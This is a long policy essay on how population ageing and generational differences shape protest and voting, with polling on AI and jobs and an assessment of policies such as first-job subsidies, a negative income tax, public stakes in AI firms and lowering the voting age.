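Respondents to the World Values Survey, which has covered about a hundred countries since 1981, say whether they have attended a peaceful demonstration, might do so, or would never do so. Someone who marched once in 1985 still counts as having attended, so older people have had more time to give that answer. The European Social Survey's question covers only the past twelve months, which makes it better for studying ageing. Daniela Melo and Daniel Stockemer found that young adults in Germany, France and Britain were more likely than older people to demonstrate and less likely to vote.

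That gap can arise in different ways. An age effect is a change that comes with growing older, such as having children or losing one's health. A cohort effect is a difference between generations that lasts from their youth. A period effect is a change that affects all ages at once, as the approach of the Iraq war did in early 2003. Cameron's *Protest Politics and Generational Change* tests these explanations with surveys from 20 democracies, covering the 1980s to the 2020s. She writes that current claims about Generation Z and protest closely resemble older claims about the baby boomers.

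A single survey cannot separate age from birth cohort, because everyone aged 25 in a given year was born in the same year. In an invented example, researchers ask people in 2000 whether they demonstrated in the past year, and ask again in 2025.

| Age | 2000 (%) | 2025 if only age matters (%) | 2025 if only cohort matters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 12 | Depends on the new generation |
| 50 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
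| 75 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

If people protest less as they get older, a country with more old people will have fewer demonstrators. But if the difference is between birth cohorts, the more active cohorts will keep protesting through middle age and into retirement, and ageing by itself will not reduce protest.

Repeated surveys help, but they do not fully solve the problem. Suppose that

chance of protesting = a × age + p × year of survey + c × year of birth.

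Age plus year of birth equals the year of the survey, so adding any number to the yearly effects of age and birth year, and subtracting it from the yearly effect of survey year, leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, a model in which protest falls by 0.2 percentage points with each year of age fits the data just as well as one in which age has no effect, protest falls by 0.2 points a year among everybody, and each birth year is 0.2 points more active than the one before. Researchers have to add an assumption, such as that people born within the same fifteen years or so form one generation, and their results depend partly on it.

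With such assumptions, studies have found real differences between generations. In western Europe, Maria Grasso found that people who came of age in the 1960s and 1970s were the most active and that later generations demonstrated less. In the United States, Neal Caren, Raj Ghoshal and Vanesa Ribas found that generation accounted for much of the change between 1973 and 2008 in who had ever attended a protest.

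About twenty years after Freedom Summer, Doug McAdam traced people who had applied to go to Mississippi and found that those who went were still more politically active than those who had withdrawn. This is good evidence that protest leaves a lasting habit, though the volunteers were then only around forty. Bad health eventually interferes with political activity. Goerres distinguishes the "young old" from the "old old", whose health problems hamper daily life and who take less part in politics of every kind.

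Age and generation probably both affect who protests. If Grasso is right, the next people to retire in western Europe will be less inclined to march than current pensioners were at the same age. The pupils who blockaded French schools in 2026 will reach 65 in the 2070s.

People do not necessarily turn to protest voting as they age, either. Goerres's report cites polls from around 2016 in which support for Geert Wilders's radical-right party fell steeply with age, to under 5% among Dutch voters over 65. Marine Le Pen's party was the most popular among French voters under 50 but only the third choice of the elderly. The polls are a decade old, and the pattern may reflect differences between generations rather than the effects of ageing.

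### Young people without work

The World Values Survey can also be used to test whether growing up in a large generation makes a young person more likely to demonstrate. Between 1995 and 2014, 38,149 people aged 15 to 29 in 51 democracies answered it. About 14% said they had joined a peaceful demonstration. The share was 50% in Italy and 1.5% in Japan, even though the two countries had similar age structures, with young people making up less than a fifth of adults in both.

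Across the 51 countries, young people were slightly more likely to have demonstrated where they made up a larger share of adults. Each extra percentage point in their share raised the odds (the chance of having demonstrated divided by the chance of not having done so) by about 0.8%. Moving from Japan's youth share of 18% to Mali's 52% would raise the odds by about 30%, which would turn a participation rate of 14% into roughly 18%.

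Ageing affects protest mainly by reducing the share of adults who are young. If that share fell from 35% to 20%, a drop of 43%, each young adult would also be about a tenth less likely to have demonstrated.

University enrolment strengthened the link between a large generation and protest, while youth unemployment weakened it. Where both were high, young people were less likely to have demonstrated than where enrolment was high and youth unemployment was low. The theory that frustrated graduates drive protest predicts the opposite. A more likely explanation is that protest takes time, money and confidence, and that graduates competing for scarce jobs put their effort into finding work.

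Individual survey answers show the same pattern. The odds of having marched were 1.9 times as high for young people with a degree as for those who had not finished secondary school, after adjusting for age, income and interest in politics. Students had 33% higher odds than the unemployed, and people with jobs had 12% higher odds than the unemployed. An unemployed graduate is therefore more likely to have marched than an unemployed person who did not finish secondary school, but slightly less likely than a graduate with a job.

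These results are weaker evidence than their direction suggests. The combined effect of unemployment and enrolment is tiny and only just statistically significant. The survey asked whether people had ever protested and whether they were currently employed, so someone who marched as a student in 2009 and was out of work in 2012 counts as an unemployed protester. The data also reflect ordinary differences in unemployment rather than a sudden collapse in graduate hiring.

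How fast unemployment rises may affect protest more than how high it is. Anna Kern, Sofie Marien and Marc Hooghe found that Europeans protested more where unemployment had risen during the financial crisis. Spain's sudden crisis and Japan's slow one fit this pattern. If AI reduces hiring a little each year, jobless graduates may react more like the Japanese in the 1990s than the Spaniards in 2011.

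### Fear for jobs

Most recent polling on AI and age comes from the United States. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. Asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the country over the next 20 years, 71% said fewer, up from 64% in 2024. Among people under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%.

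The same survey asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited. Between 2021 and 2026, the share who said it did rose from 31% to 55% among people under 30 and from 43% to 59% among those over 65. Most of the increase among older people had happened by 2023, whereas concern among the young rose 16 points between 2024 and 2026, about when the payroll data show their hiring in jobs exposed to AI falling.

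Polls differ on whether young people are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, found that 81% of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) expected AI to reduce job opportunities, against 66% of baby boomers. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults a very similar question in May and found the young somewhat less likely than the old to expect fewer jobs. Polls of this size include only a few hundred people in each age group, and the two used different interviewing methods, so the differences between age groups are uncertain, but most people of every age expect fewer jobs.

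Worry about one's own job follows a different pattern, with the youngest adults less concerned than the next age group. Quinnipiac University surveyed 800 employed people and found that 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. The share was 26% among Generation Z and 34% among millennials. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults. In the first, from February and March, 29% of those aged 18 to 29 and 44% of those aged 30 to 49 were worried about losing their job or hours to AI.

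The youngest workers thus seem less worried than people whose jobs AI has so far affected less. One reason may be that surveys of workers miss people who were never hired, and most of the losses have come from reduced hiring. Young people who settled for less exposed work can also truthfully say that their jobs are safe. But YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports that in May, 60% of adults under 30 were very or somewhat worried about jobs that they and their families depend on, compared with 51% of all adults.

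The share of U.S. workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven percentage points in a year to 27%, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has found the same fear among younger workers in Europe. In his four-country survey, Jacobs found that workers aged 41 or under saw a substantially higher risk of AI replacing them than older workers did.

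### Regulation, data centres and a share of the profits

The table also includes results from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. The figures for worry about one's own job exclude people who said they were not working.

| View | Source | 18–29 (%) | 30–49 (%) | 50–64 (%) | 65+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will mean fewer US jobs | McClain and Park | 73 | 74 | 72 | 63 |
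| Worried about own job or hours | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 33 | 48 | 40 | 30 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 74 | 64 | 67 | 70 |
| Opposes new data centres in own area | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 70 | 60 | 58 | 57 |
| Very concerned that AI could escape human control | Verasight | 34 | 43 | 52 | 56 |
| Would put half of AI firms' stock in a public fund | Verasight | 81 | 69 | 66 | 62 |

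Views on regulating AI differ little by age. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, "too little" was by far the most common answer in every age group. Older people support some safety rules more strongly. In the Verasight poll, 60% of those over 65 and 45% of those under 30 strongly supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Older respondents were also more concerned about AI systems that humans could no longer control. An old electorate therefore gives governments no reason to regulate AI less, though it may care more about catastrophes than about graduate hiring.

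Opposition to data centres is strongest among young people but is also growing fast among older people. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 58% to 70% among people under 30 and from 41% to 57% among people over 65. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. The interviewers offered only those three reasons, so the poll doesn't show whether anger about jobs also plays a part.

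The proposal for a public fund comes from Senator Bernie Sanders. The Verasight question credited it only to "a Senator", described a law that would make AI companies hand half of their shares to a publicly owned fund, and asked whether respondents supported or opposed it. Support fell with age, but even among people over 65 it was 62%. Suppose 12% of voters were under 30, 25% were 30 to 49, 25% were 50 to 64 and 38% were 65 or older, which would be an older electorate than Germany's. Support would be

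0.12 × 81 + 0.25 × 69 + 0.25 × 66 + 0.38 × 62 ≈ 67%,

compared with 69% in the survey. On this question, ageing barely changes the majority. The wording did not mention any cost to people whose pensions hold shares in these companies, and an opposing campaign certainly would.

Support depends more on age when the money comes as a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. In a 2020 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *More Americans oppose than favor the government providing a universal basic income*, young people favoured the idea by about two to one, while far fewer older people supported it. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the question did not mention AI.

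Many people would rather have a guaranteed job than a basic income. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti describes a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that machines did almost all paid work. Equal ownership of the machines by all citizens was the most popular arrangement, with little difference by age. Younger and older people preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income, while the middle-aged were more evenly split. When Data for Progress asked voters about taxing AI companies, 74% favoured using the money for a job creation programme and 59% favoured using it for a basic income.

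The young also seem to want assets more than cash. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits was the first choice in nearly every group except the youngest, who leaned towards public ownership stakes, share transfers and retraining. This would make sense for people with forty working years left, since a parliament can cancel a payment more easily than it can take back shares. Jacobs found that, among people willing to leave their current jobs for some guaranteed income, those under 30 wanted 73% of their salary on average and those over 55 wanted 78%.

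### Experiments on the threat of automation

Polls cannot show whether fear of AI makes people want redistribution, because people who already favour redistribution may be more likely to express fear. Experiments deal with this by giving information to only some respondents, chosen at random.

In 2019, before current AI systems existed, the political scientist Baobao Zhang circulated *No Rage Against the Machines*, a paper on three experiments in which she told American workers about the past and expected effects of automation on jobs. Those who read the information became more convinced that automation threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change.

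In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Zhang and Anil Menon gave about 2,400 American adults different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive: 2026, 2030 or 2060. Earlier dates made people somewhat more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not noticeably increase support for retraining or a basic income, even when the date was two years away.

Other evidence is less clear-cut. Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), found that changing American workers' estimates of their own risk did affect their preferences for redistribution and their intention to join a union. Their study focused on respondents' own chances of losing a job, while Zhang's focused mostly on American jobs in general. People can believe that AI will destroy many jobs and still expect to keep their own, as Quinnipiac's poll also suggests.

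These experiments are better evidence about how people respond to warnings than to layoffs, so they don't necessarily contradict the European finding that exposure to robots raised support for the radical right. Participants only read a paragraph about automation, whereas a factory closure changes a person's income, neighbours and children's prospects, and politicians then compete for years over whom to blame. The experiments suggest that governments will not build support for costly preparations just by publishing forecasts.

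Who proposes a policy can also affect support for it. Verasight told a random half of its respondents that the public fund was Sanders's idea. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Among people under 30, it was 81% without his name and 69% with it, though some of that gap may be chance, since each half included perhaps 150 to 200 people that age. The support a plan had in June 2026 could shrink considerably once people associated it with one party.

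### From opinions to action

Opinions about AI are unsettled. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, and their answers on data centres correlated at only 0.55, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to the rest. Overall opposition rose by 12 points in four months. The opposed majority is new and could grow or disappear before an election.

Polls are also too coarse to predict protest. The June and July survey had a margin of error of 3.5 points, or about nine million American adults, which is more than the highest estimate of turnout at the October 2025 "No Kings" marches, one of the largest days of protest in American history. Even a perfect poll of attitudes would not identify the small fraction of an angry majority who will march, and saying that one "might" demonstrate is a poor predictor of doing so.

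Organisation helps turn willingness to protest into action, and a planned data centre gives its opponents a specific project to organise against. That may be why opposition to data centres, at 61%, has already stopped projects, while the 71% who expect AI to reduce jobs have not formed a movement with a similar effect.

Attitudes predict votes better than they predict marches, because voting takes little effort and many people do it anyway. But voters also weigh other issues. A retired woman may support a public fund and oppose the local data centre, then choose a party for its promise on pensions. Most of these polls measure support for AI policies, and few measure whether people would change their vote to get them.

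## What this means for governing transformative AI

Most Americans of every age want stricter rules for AI, but a government can ignore a majority that does not protest. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, have warned that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time (Guggenheim, WP Intelligence). If they are right, governments will have to decide who pays for the change and how fast to let it happen. An old population could give them more time to decide, but it could also remove their main reason to hurry, or lead voters to protect people who already have jobs.

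### Whether ageing buys time

On the hopeful view, a parliament in a country with a median age of 45 has time to replace policies that fail, because nobody is likely to overthrow the state in the meantime. The record of mature countries since 2000 supports this. Old countries also have tax offices, pension systems and health insurance that they can extend. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that societies already know how to deal with insecurity and that more productive technology makes the solutions easier to afford. His editor adds that most Americans have no job at any given time, since children, pensioners and full-time carers live on other people's income.

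Bruenig may be right about what a state can afford, but new programmes also take time. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) simulates an economy that adopts AI quickly and a government that responds late. When small transfers arrive more than two years late, labour's share of income falls by over 40%. When transfers three times as large arrive within six months, the share stays above 40%. Both the size and the timing of the transfers differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delay. The paper's estimate that retraining programmes and changes to working hours need roughly three to ten years is more useful. If AI spreads fast, only monetary policy and benefits that rise automatically with unemployment can therefore act in time.

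Job losses may also come in a rush. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of the jobs lost to automation disappear in the first year of a recession. Suppose AI makes 5% of American jobs unnecessary over several years of growth, and employers make 90% of the cuts when the next recession comes. Then

0.05 × 0.90 × 160 million ≈ 7 million

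people lose their jobs in about a year, after a long period in which the figures looked reassuring. Spain's losses after 2008 were sudden in this way, unlike Japan's.

An ageing population probably lowers the risk of a violent collapse while institutions adjust, but it doesn't make them adjust. Japan's government took a quarter of a century to set up its programme for the ice-age generation, and nothing forced it to act sooner.

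### Whether calm removes an alarm

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich share their income when they fear a revolt. If ageing makes revolt unlikely, an elite could keep the gains from AI without much risk. Two recent arguments about AI suggest that the elite could then keep those gains permanently.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. A government funded by oil has less need of educated, healthy taxpayers, and many such governments have neglected their people. Drago and Laine argue that once AI can do most work, states and companies everywhere will have the same weak incentive to invest in ordinary people. They expect firms to replace junior staff first and then more senior staff, which fits the American payroll data so far.

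The second is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, audiences, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose influence even if no AI system rebels. Losses in one area also speed up losses in another, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their profits to change the law.

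Neither argument depends on age, but ageing can be added to both. A state's gain from investing in one more person is roughly

extra tax from their work + unrest avoided + votes won.

In the invented figures below, schooling and health care for one person cost the state 60.

| Country | Tax | Unrest avoided | Votes | Total | Worth the 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young autocracy, no AI | 90 | 35 | 0 | 125 | Yes |
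| Young autocracy, AI does most work | 30 | 35 | 0 | 65 | Yes |
| Old autocracy, AI does most work | 30 | 15 | 0 | 45 | No |
| Old democracy, AI does most work | 30 | 15 | 30 | 75 | Yes |

Neither AI nor ageing alone would end the investment in this example, but together they do unless people can vote. The old democracy would also stop investing if older voters cared so little about the young that schooling won only 10 in votes, because the total would then fall to 55.

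The comparison with oil has mixed support. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries as far back as 1800 and found that oil dependence did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appeared after the 1970s, when governments took control of the oil from foreign companies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it taxes the profits at 78%. But a company can shift AI profits to another country much more easily than oil profits, because oil fields cannot move.

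Oman fits the alarm argument better. Its sultan spent little on his people, and in the 1960s a rebellion began in Dhofar province. His son Qaboos deposed him in 1970 and spent oil money on schools, roads and hospitals while his army, with British and Iranian help, defeated the rebels. Oman's population was very young at the time. An older, peaceful population might have waited longer for this spending.

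Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for leaving out meaningful opposition. In both, he writes, every feedback makes the danger worse as society slides towards catastrophe. He thinks people will react to what they expect AI to do, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. He calls the resulting upheaval a social singularity and thinks it could come before AI is powerful enough to disempower anyone.

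Rapidly growing American opposition to data centres is some evidence for his view. But resistance can fail, as it did in Hong Kong, and it often succeeds only when soldiers stop defending the government. A ruler with automated surveillance and weapons would need fewer soldiers, which would weaken protest in countries with young and old populations alike.

The alarm argument is therefore strongest for autocracies with old populations. China is the most important of them because it is one of the two leading AI powers. Chinese leaders watch for discontent and sometimes pay to reduce it, as they did with laid-off workers around 2000. They would have less reason to pay if they no longer needed workers or their cooperation. In democracies, the argument depends on how older people vote.

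### Whether pressure moves to ballots and local councils

Voters, unions and town councils can stop a technology without threatening violence, and they often do it to protect people who already have jobs. Garekar reports that the American union federation AFL-CIO wants guarantees against layoffs and pay cuts from AI, and that National Nurses United, with more than 225,000 members, insists on approving any technology that affects patient care. In May 2026 journalists won an arbitration case that forced Politico's owner to shut down two AI tools that had published reports full of errors. After a three-day strike in 2024, American dockworkers won a contract that keeps out fully automated equipment until 2030.

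Such agreements can hurt people who are looking for their first job. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, 40 of whom leave each year, and AI reduces the number it needs to 900. If a contract forbids layoffs, the firm can still reach 900 by hiring nobody for

100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 years.

Under labor contracts that protect every current employee, firms stop hiring graduates for two or three years. Japanese companies did much the same in the 1990s. Only current employees vote on these contracts, so the graduates have no say.

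An old electorate can also impose a sudden limit on a technology. In 2010 the German government extended the lives of the country's nuclear reactors. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it ordered the oldest ones shut, and parliament then voted to close the rest by 2022. Germany's median age was then about 45. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the closures cost about $12 billion a year, mostly because coal plants replaced the reactors and polluted the air. Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, so the accident gave an existing majority the chance to end it. Polls on AI are newer and their results less settled, but an AI disaster could have a similar effect.

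Whether a sudden limit would help depends on its form. A national rule requiring a dangerous type of model to pass safety tests would address the danger directly. A town that refuses a data centre may spare its residents noise and higher bills, but it doesn't save office jobs, because the centre is built elsewhere and a model running in Texas can do the work of a clerk in Pennsylvania.

This argument has the most evidence of the three, since votes, contracts and planning decisions have already changed what companies do. It is also the hardest to call good or bad, because the same pressure could lead to careful regulation or to a patchwork of rules that protects people in their fifties and leaves people in their twenties to bear the harm.

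### Old countries that need the machines

Ageing encouraged firms to buy robots, and it may give governments a similar reason to favour AI. Income per person is

output per worker × share of people who work.

If ageing lowers the share of people who work from 50% to 45%, output per worker has to rise by 11% to keep average income the same. A country with a growing workforce can delay a technology and still grow, but one with a shrinking workforce may get poorer during the delay, which would affect its pension system first.

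Japan has an old population and has regulated AI fairly lightly. It legalised some driverless vehicles in 2023, and its 2025 AI law promotes research and use and contains no fines. It has been more cautious about ride-hailing. In 2024, short of taxi drivers, it allowed private drivers to carry paying passengers, but only under the management of taxi companies. Other places with old populations have been stricter about AI. The European Union, with a median age of about 45, has the most detailed AI law in the world, and Italy, one of its oldest members, blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023 over privacy. Too few countries have regulated AI for long enough to test whether the age of a population affects how strictly its government regulates.

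A shortage of workers is a weaker reason to automate quickly than it seems, because AI is replacing a different kind of work from the kind that lacks workers. Japan's health ministry expects the country to need 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. Current AI systems can write reports and code but cannot yet lift a patient out of bed. If the Japanese government sped up office automation, the country might have too many clerks and still have too few care workers.

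If old countries do feel that they have too much to lose by slowing down, an international agreement to pause or limit AI would be harder to reach. It would hurt them more than young countries, and China, whose workforce is shrinking, is one of the countries whose consent would matter most. Older voters could make an agreement easier to reach, since in American polls they worry more than the young about AI escaping human control.

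### Service jobs in young countries

AI has spread more slowly in countries with young populations. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over half of people use AI in some countries, but probably under 10% do in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most workers there farm, trade or do manual jobs that a language model cannot do.

AI threatens jobs that these countries hoped to create. Factories now need fewer workers than they did when South Korea and China grew rich, so several governments have looked to services that people can sell abroad by phone or internet. These include customer support and basic programming, which are among the tasks that AI does best. The Philippines, with a median age of about 26, employs about 1.8 million people in call centres and other outsourced office work. Nigeria started a programme in 2023 to train three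 million people in technical skills, partly so they could work for foreign clients.

If foreign clients use AI instead of hiring Nigerians, Nigeria will have people with certificates and no clients, rather than layoffs. That is closer to Goldstone's account of educated people without suitable positions than anything now happening in Japan. The country has about 50 million people aged 15 to 24. Emigration may relieve less of this pressure than it used to, although rich countries' need for nurses and carers will grow. Cheap AI could also help, for instance by giving village clinics and small firms advice they could not otherwise afford. Nobody knows whether such benefits will outweigh the loss of foreign work.

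A policy in an old, rich country can shift unrest to a young, poor one. If Britain or the United States taxes AI firms to support its own displaced workers, none of that money reaches a call-centre worker in Manila who lost the same kind of job.

### Subsidies for first jobs

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on how far each protects people's welfare and political power, whether it would work in different scenarios, and whether a government could carry it out. The working paper behind it, of the same title, uses a system of AI agents to compare 24 measures across scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human labour. It recommends starting with policies that governments would not regret in any scenario. The method is quick and consistent, but its results are the judgements of AI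 models about policies, most of which have never been tried. Jacobs and Imas also work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company would pay some of the taxes evaluated.

The most direct way to address a shortage of first jobs is to pay employers to offer them. Starting in 2007, Sweden cut the payroll tax on young workers, eventually by half. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that this raised youth employment by two to three percentage points. Johan Egebark and Niklas Kaunitz found a smaller effect and calculated that each additional job cost more than four times as much as hiring someone at the average wage.

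The cost is high because employers also collect the subsidy for people they would have hired anyway. Suppose a government pays €5,000 a year for each young worker, and their number rises from 1,000 to 1,050. The cost per extra job is

(1,050 × €5,000) ÷ 50 = €105,000.

Paying only for hires above last year's number would cost far less, but firms in decline would get nothing, and they may be the ones replacing junior workers with AI.

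Unlike Sweden, a government that subsidizes trainees during rapid automation would have to keep raising the subsidy as AI gets cheaper. If a trainee costs €40,000 and an AI system that does the same work costs €38,000, a subsidy of €2,000 is enough. If the system's price falls to €19,000 the next year, the subsidy has to be €21,000. A government cannot keep up such increases for long. The subsidy makes more sense as payment for training, because a firm that hires no juniors saves money while the whole industry runs short of experienced staff a decade later. On that reasoning, it should go to jobs that teach something AI cannot yet do, and end when the training does.

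Anthropic has collected outside proposals that include taxes on automation, which raise money and protect jobs. In a country with too few workers, however, these taxes would also discourage the use of machines that nobody objects to.

### Income support

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to the level of unemployment. At 10% unemployment, the company would prioritise expanded unemployment insurance, with extra help for particular industries. If AI replaced most human labour, it would consider basic income and shared ownership, though it says it is less certain about that case.

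Unemployment insurance misses many of the people whom AI has affected so far. In most countries it pays only those who have worked and contributed, so a graduate who never found a job gets little or nothing. Wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a laid-off worker takes a new job at lower pay, excludes that graduate too. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied an American version, open only to workers aged 50 or over who had lost jobs to foreign trade, and found that it got people back to work sooner and roughly paid for itself.

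*Economic Policy for AGI* builds its strategy on a negative income tax, which doesn't require a work history. It pays

guarantee − (withdrawal rate × earnings).

With an income guarantee of €12,000 that falls by 50 cents for each euro earned, someone with no earnings gets €12,000, someone earning €10,000 gets €7,000, and payments stop at €24,000. Among 1,000 adults, suppose 100 earn nothing, 200 earn €12,000 and the rest earn more than €24,000. The scheme pays out €2.4 million, while a basic income of €12,000 for everyone pays out €12 million. Better-off people would return most of that difference in higher taxes, but the smaller sum is easier to get through a parliament. Payments also rise automatically when people lose work, so nobody would have to wait for politicians to act.

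The United States tested negative income taxes in four experiments between 1968 and 1982. Men worked slightly less, and married women cut their hours more. Discouraging some work is less of a problem if AI has reduced the demand for labor.

Money does not replace everything a job provides. When Jacobs asked people what they would do if they lost their jobs and received a basic income, 79% of those who work mainly for the pay chose leisure. Of those who work mainly for status, 55% would look for paid work again or start a business, and they might not find any work. Workers who thought AI was likely to take their job would also leave it for a lower income than other workers would. Jacobs cannot tell whether the fear came before the willingness to accept less, but if fear lowers what people ask for, it is better to settle the terms of income support before layoffs begin.

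*On AI* (Sperling 2026) rejects this approach. Gene Sperling, who ran the White House National Economic Council under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, says that basic income was a plan for accepting permanently high joblessness, and that newer proposals for an equal "AI dividend" have the same fault. He wants full employment to be the goal. Voters mostly agree with him, and countries with old populations have useful care work to fund. His goal is compatible with a negative income tax, and a government unsure how many jobs AI would remove could sensibly pursue both. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner 2026) starts from the same uncertainty. It examines different combinations of faster growth, job losses, inequality and rising capital income, because each has different consequences for the federal debt.

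### Public stakes in AI firms

In an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho point out that people who have little saved when they lose their jobs to AI would have no way to support themselves. Most people in their twenties have little saved. A public stake in AI companies would give them some capital before it became too expensive to buy.

The fund that Senator Sanders proposes would get its half of the companies through a one-time tax, which they would pay in shares. Garekar reports that President Trump, who agrees with Sanders on little else, was also preparing in June 2026 to discuss government stakes with the heads of AI firms. The payout from such a fund is easy to estimate. If the companies were worth $10 trillion together, and the fund paid out 4% of its half each year, each of about 270 million American adults would get

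(0.5 × $10 trillion × 0.04) ÷ 270 million ≈ $740 a year.

A stake in the companies would pay about $740 at their current value, which nobody can live on. If AI replaced so much labour that the companies became worth ten times as much, the stake would pay $7,400. The payment therefore grows with the size of the shock, without any new law. Current shareholders, including pension funds, bear the cost.

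Alaska has run a similar program since 1982, paying every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time. It also created voters who defend it. When the state asked in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, about 83% of voters said no. But in 2016, after the oil price fell, the governor cut the dividend by half, and it has mostly stayed below what the old formula would have paid. Shares are harder to take back than a benefit only if people hold the shares themselves.

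A state that owned half of its AI companies would also have a reason to let them grow quickly, because it would lose money each time its regulators delayed a model for safety reasons. Governments that own oil companies face the same conflict over climate policy. Holding the shares in a fund without voting rights, run separately from the regulator, would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

### Votes and seats for the young

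Lowering the voting age to 16 costs almost nothing and changes the electorate only slightly. Germany has about 1.5 million citizens aged 16 and 17, compared with 60 million people who can vote. Adding them would move the middle of the ranking down by 750,000 people. Each year of age around 55 contains about 1.2 million voters, so the median voter would become

750,000 ÷ 1.2 million ≈ 0.6 years

younger, or about seven months.

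Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007. Studies there found that 16- and 17-year-olds voted at higher rates than people aged 18 to 20, and that their choices matched their stated views about as well as older people's did. Lowering the voting age might matter most in a country like France, where pupils could not vote in 2026. Younger voters would not necessarily support redistribution or limits on AI. In Germany's 2024 European election, the first in which 16-year-olds could vote, the radical-right AfD won about 16% of voters under 25.

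Some countries reserve seats for young people instead. Uganda has reserved five seats for them since the 1990s, in a parliament of more than 500. Critics say the ruling party controls who wins them, and five members can always be outvoted. Reserved seats would probably do less for the young than proportional elections or a lower minimum age for candidates, and none of these reforms would be fast enough to affect the first years of an AI shock.

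### Reading three countries from five indicators

The table compares Japan, the United States and Nigeria on five indicators that could help a government judge how worried to be about unrest. It uses the latest comparable figures. The second row is an upper limit, calculated with the earlier formula for young people shut out of AI-exposed jobs.

| Indicator | Japan | United States | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
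| People aged 15–24, % of adults | 11 | 16 | 35 |
| Young people AI may have kept out of exposed jobs, % of adults | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Official unemployment, ages 15–24, % | 4 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Turnout in a recent national election, % | 58 (2025) | 64 (2024) | 27 (2023) |
| People with at least one social benefit, % | 98 | 76 | 11 |

A simple way to combine them is to give each country 1 to 3 points per row, with 3 for the most worrying figure. Low turnout counts as worrying because it suggests people are not expressing grievances through elections. Japan gets 7 points, the United States 11 and Nigeria 12.

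That ranking is uncertain because it depends on how unemployment is defined and how the factors are weighted. Nigeria's unemployment rate is low because its statistics office changed the definition in 2023 and now counts anyone who worked for at least an hour in the week as employed. Under the old definition, the rate for this age group was 53% in late 2020. With that figure, Nigeria scores 13 points and the United States 10. If AI's direct effect on jobs counted double instead, the United States would score 14 and Nigeria 13. The evidence doesn't show which weights are right.

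Several of the figures are also weak. Nigeria last held a census in 2006, so its youth share is a projection. The second row applies the American hiring gap to Lagos and Tokyo, where nobody has measured it. Nigerian turnout is a share of registered voters, while American turnout is a share of eligible citizens. The last row counts an Osaka retiree with a full pension the same as a family with one small payment, and it doesn't show whether a jobless graduate gets help.

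Only the first row comes with an estimated effect on violence. Urdal's estimate of just over 4% more risk per percentage point of youth share would give Nigeria a little more than twice the American risk of a new armed conflict. But the United States lies outside the range of most of his data, and Nigeria has been fighting Boko Haram since 2009, so its own history is a better guide than its age structure.

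The indicators are more useful when read separately. AI layoffs pose little risk to Nigeria today, but the country would face a large risk if service jobs never came, since few Nigerians have benefits or vote. Its next general election is due in early 2027. The United States has the largest shock to young office workers and the widest choice of legal ways to express anger. SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute, puts unemployment among new American graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. If it keeps rising, the most likely response is protest votes and local vetoes.

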